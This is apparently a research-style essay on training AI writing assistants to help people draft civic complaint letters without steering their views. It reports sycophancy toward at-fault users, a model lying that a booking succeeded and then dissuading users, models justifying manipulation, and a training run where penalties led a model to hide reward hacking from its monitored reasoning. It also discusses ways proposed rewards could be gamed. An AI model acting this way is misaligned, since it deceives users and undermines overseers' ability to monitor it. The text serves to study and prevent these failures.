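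The original model told 34% of the writers who were at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate unchanged, and every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training pool raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model could still distinguish at-fault writers from the others about as well as before, but it became more likely to side with writers in both groups. Its endorsement of at-fault writers rose by almost as much when they asked it to be honest (11 points) as when they didn't (13 points).

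When the simulated users stated what they wanted during training, the model mostly took the side of the validation-seekers and became stricter with the rest. This fits the targeting Williams and colleagues found. We can't tell from the apartment-block message whether its writer wants an accurate letter or a fierce one, so a model trained on both kinds of user might make everyone's letter a little fiercer. This is a guess based on one small model and a different task, but a developer can test it by varying the mix of users, which Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting.

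Replacing the user's reaction with another model's score may not help much. Zhang and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant based on a model's rating of the whole conversation, with instructions that never mentioned agreement. About three quarters of the effect remained, probably because the rater could see how pleased the users were. A developer who uses a model to score drafts should therefore hide the user's reaction from that model.

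### Signals that don't depend on immediate approval

The table lists five other things a developer could reward.

| Signal | Data it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment across mirrored pairs | Matched conversations on many issues | Proposal; developers use paired prompts for testing |
| Even reflection of the user's points | Conversations with every point labelled by side | Proposal |
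| A penalty for unflagged additions | A record of where each part of a draft came from | Proposal |
| Later endorsement | Follow-up with real users after days or weeks | Proposal; researchers have trained on users' behaviour over several time spans |
| Recovery of a simulated user's hidden view | Simulated users who express a known view badly | Researchers have tried similar rewards for preferences and documents |

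A reward for equal treatment would discourage the assistant from favouring one side. For example, it could lose points for asking supporters of the block to justify themselves more often than opponents. This reward needs no ratings from users, but the assistant could get a perfect score by giving everyone the same vague letter about having concerns. It could also equalise only what the judge counts, asking each side two challenging questions but making one side's much harder to answer.

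To reward summaries that preserve the balance of the user's points, the developer could compare the share of those points that favour one side with the share in the assistant's summary. If the score is 1 minus the difference, a summary that turns a 5 to 5 split into 4 to 1 gets 1 − (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.7. The model could score well while still steering, by picking the strongest points on one side and the weakest on the other, or by asking more questions about the lorries before summarising. Those questions would lead the user to say more against the block, so a lopsided summary would match the conversation. With simulated users, the developer can detect uneven questioning by comparing the summary with everything in the user's profile, including points the assistant never asked about.

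The penalty for unflagged additions would apply to each claim, label or strengthened phrase that the assistant added without telling the user. It would have applied to "as happens with every development in this town" in the poor draft of the apartment-block letter. A judge can check this easily by comparing the draft with the conversation. But a model could avoid the penalty by asking "Would you call it overdevelopment?" and waiting for a yes. It could also flag so many trivial changes that the user stops reading the notes. So the record should show who first raised each idea, and the reward should favour short notes. If the penalty is too large, the model will copy out the user's phrases.

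Later endorsement is the only one of the five signals that comes from asking real people whether they stand by their statement. It is slow, and each user gives only one answer about a whole conversation, so the model learns little about which question or phrase led to that answer. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a related method that predicts several user behaviours over different time spans rather than a single positive reaction. The developer can then reward some behaviours and penalise others if the model starts exploiting one. But a user may keep returning to an assistant even if they no longer agree with the letter it wrote.

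The main problem with rewarding later endorsement is that it also rewards lasting persuasion. If an assistant convinces the user that the block is dangerous and they still believe it a month later, it scores as well as one that found out what they meant. A bland statement would also score well because nobody has much reason to disown it. The developer would need to combine later endorsement with a signal that detects the assistant's influence, such as the comparison between assistants with opposite leanings.

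### Recovering a hidden view

For the fifth signal, a developer writes a view and has a simulated user express it badly. The assistant sees only the conversation, and its reward depends on how much of the hidden view appears in the finished statement, not on anyone's approval. For the apartment block, the hidden view might be "I mainly object to the lack of consultation, I'd still find the building slightly too tall, and I support new housing elsewhere." The simulated user would start with "It's like nobody asked us."

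STaR-GATE, the model trained to ask better questions about people's preferences, used simulated users with written profiles in much this way. *CollabLLM* (2025), by Shirley Wu and colleagues, is another close precedent. Its training simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply and scores the outcome rather than the reply alone, so a clarifying question can earn a reward even though it doesn't answer anything yet. In a document-writing task, the simulated user has a particular article in mind, and part of the score depends on how closely the assistant's final text resembles it. Neither project tested whether the assistant had influenced a political or moral view.

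A model could exploit this reward by including every complaint it can think of. Suppose the hidden view has four points and the letter makes ten, including those four. The letter recovers the whole view, but 60% of it is invented. The developer could score the letter with the F1 measure, which combines the share of the hidden view recovered (1.0) with the share of the letter that belongs to it (0.4):

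F1 = 2 × 1.0 × 0.4 / (1.0 + 0.4) ≈ 0.57

A letter with only the four correct points would score 1.

Leading questions are harder to prevent. If the simulated user's view never changes, the assistant can ask "Is it the traffic?", get a "no" and try something else, losing only a few seconds. A real user may start worrying about traffic after being asked. Training against users who can't be influenced gives the model no reason to avoid influencing people, so some simulated users should be suggestible. They might adopt a wrong suggestion half the time and keep talking about it, while the reward still depends on their original view. People accepted roughly half of the altered answers in the Swedish choice blindness experiments, but nobody knows the right rate for an assistant's questions.

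A fixed target also fails to allow for people improving their view during a conversation, as when the apartment-block user realises they would have wanted two fewer storeys. The developer could include such conclusions in the profile and have the simulated user reach them only after an open question. Other simulated users should have no settled view. With these users, the assistant would score best by telling them that their words fit more than one complaint.

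### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users tend to disclose too much too early. Zhu and colleagues, who built the simulated smokers for testing counsellors, compared them with real smokers talking to the same counselling chatbot. Ordinary simulated smokers, whose instructions contained their full profile, disclosed up to 20% of their motivations, barriers and possible next steps in the first few turns, much more than real smokers did. An assistant trained on such users wouldn't learn to help someone who can't yet say what is wrong.

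Judged against their profiles, the simulated smokers also invented facts in 55% of their turns, compared with 7% for the real smokers. Zhu and colleagues had extracted the profiles from conversations with real smokers, which probably makes the real smokers look more consistent, but the difference is large. It matters a lot for a recovery reward because if the simulated resident invents a complaint about noise, the assistant will lose points for faithfully including it.

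Zhu and colleagues reduced both problems by hiding most of the profile from the model playing the smoker. A separate controller revealed at most one new item per turn, and only if the counsellor had asked about that kind of item. If the counsellor asked about three or more kinds at once, it revealed nothing. Facts still appeared from nowhere in 47% of turns.

The choice of simulated user also changed which counsellors succeeded. A deliberately confrontational counsellor got 89% of the ordinary simulated smokers to commit to a next step, but none of the controlled ones. A model trained with the ordinary smokers could easily learn that pressure works. The result for the controlled smokers isn't evidence about real people either, because their rules made them resist confrontation. Before training with simulated residents, a developer should compare them with real ones, especially on how often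 they correct a wrong paraphrase. The developer should repeat the comparison later, because the trained model may have learned to exploit the simulation.

### Combining recovery with equal treatment

Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for recovering hidden views but subtracts something for serving one side better than the other:

reward = mean recovery − w × gap between the sides

The weight w sets how much the gap matters. The table uses invented results to compare two assistants with one that only repeats the user's words.

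| | Opponents' views recovered | Supporters' views recovered | Reward, w = 0 | Reward, w = 0.5 | Reward, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Assistant B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Repeats the user | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A comes first when w, the weight on the gap, is 0. Its reward is 0.75 − 0.3w, which falls below B's reward of 0.70 once w exceeds 1/6 (about 0.17), and below that of the assistant that repeats the user once w exceeds 5/6 (about 0.83). At w = 1, A's reward is 0.45, which puts it last.

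The ranking at w = 1 is questionable because A recovers more of both sides' views than the assistant that only repeats them. The ranking can be defended, since the council reads letters from both sides and A gives opponents a larger advantage. But a weight this high also rewards making the better letters worse. If A recovered 0.6 of opponents' views instead of 0.9, its reward would rise from 0.45 to 0.60, even though no supporter would be better off.

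This happens whenever w is above 0.5. Raising the better-served side's recovery score by 0.1 raises the mean by 0.05 and widens the gap by 0.1, so the reward changes by 0.05 − 0.1w. At 0.5, the reward equals the lower of the two scores, so raising the higher one doesn't change the reward. A weight of about 0.4 seems a reasonable start. It still ranks B above A, 0.70 to 0.63, and never rewards writing a worse letter.

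Chance differences between the sides also lower the reward. If recovery varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the developer tests 25 conversations per side, an assistant that treats both sides equally will still show an average gap of about 0.06, because the gap can't be negative. With w at 1, that lowers the reward by more than the 0.05 difference between the mean scores of A and B. The developer needs more than 25 conversations per side, and should calculate the gap separately for each issue so that opposite leans don't cancel out.

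### Training from written principles

Developers can also train a model on written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's Constitution. A model can revise its own answers to fit the rules, or another model can reward answers that follow them. In *deliberative alignment*, an OpenAI method, the model learns to reason about the relevant rules before it answers. Developers can write rules about behavior that is hard to count, for example "don't suggest a complaint before the user has had a chance to describe the problem".

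OpenAI reports that its newer models follow the Model Spec better than its older ones and considers most of the improvement genuine. Its tests cover the whole document with a small number of examples, so they provide little evidence about how a model handles a half-formed complaint. OpenAI says that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, and that deliberative alignment helps but doesn't fully solve this.

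Anthropic has said that it rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of character traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This training may have contributed to Claude's scores for even-handedness, but Anthropic hasn't published a comparison with the same model trained without those traits. That trait also mainly concerns what Claude says in its own voice.

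Williams and colleagues tried something related when they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Giving that model a list of principles didn't clearly work better than simply telling it to look for harm. This is weak evidence about training on principles, because the filter only removed bad examples and added no examples of good behaviour. It does suggest that a rule is only as useful as the judge's ability to recognise when a model breaks it, and "Is it the traffic?" looks harmless to a judge who sees only one conversation.

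Nobody has shown how much training on written principles reduces steering when people are still working out their views. A developer could measure this by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they get the rules about steering, then comparing them on mirrored pairs and in a trial with real users.

### Whether penalties would only hide the steering

If a developer penalises steering that a judge can see, the model might learn to steer in ways the judge can't. In October 2026, alongside Dragan and Popa's post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google published a partly similar result about *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. In one training run, a penalty for such shortcuts also affected the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

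*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's report about a training run in which a penalty had access to the model's reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty was therefore probably the cause, though this was a small run and not part of any released model.

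The analogy is limited because a model's reasoning describes its behaviour, and removing the description leaves the behaviour in place, whereas a letter is what the user sends. If a penalty stops the assistant from writing "overdevelopment" in a letter whose author never complained about that, the letter is better, whatever the model's reasoning.

But the steering could move to another part of the conversation. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The model first learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. After the researchers filtered out conversations with that lie, it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. An assistant penalised for adding complaints to drafts could similarly start asking questions that lead users to add the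 complaints themselves.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, even when they made up as much as 75% of it, only slightly reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, although the model did better on standard safety tests. Zhang and colleagues' models also looked normal on standard tests of sycophancy. A developer therefore needs tests designed for this kind of help, and should keep some of them out of training.

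It would also make sense to leave the model's reasoning out of the reward, so that testers can look there for plans such as making a complaint sound more serious. This check isn't reliable, though, because the models that Williams and colleagues trained often justified manipulation as good for the user. Trials with real users are more reliable. Suppose training cuts unflagged additions from three per letter to none, but residents who use assistants with opposite private opinions still end up with complaints that differ as much as before. The assistant would then still be steering them, probably through its questions or what it leaves out.
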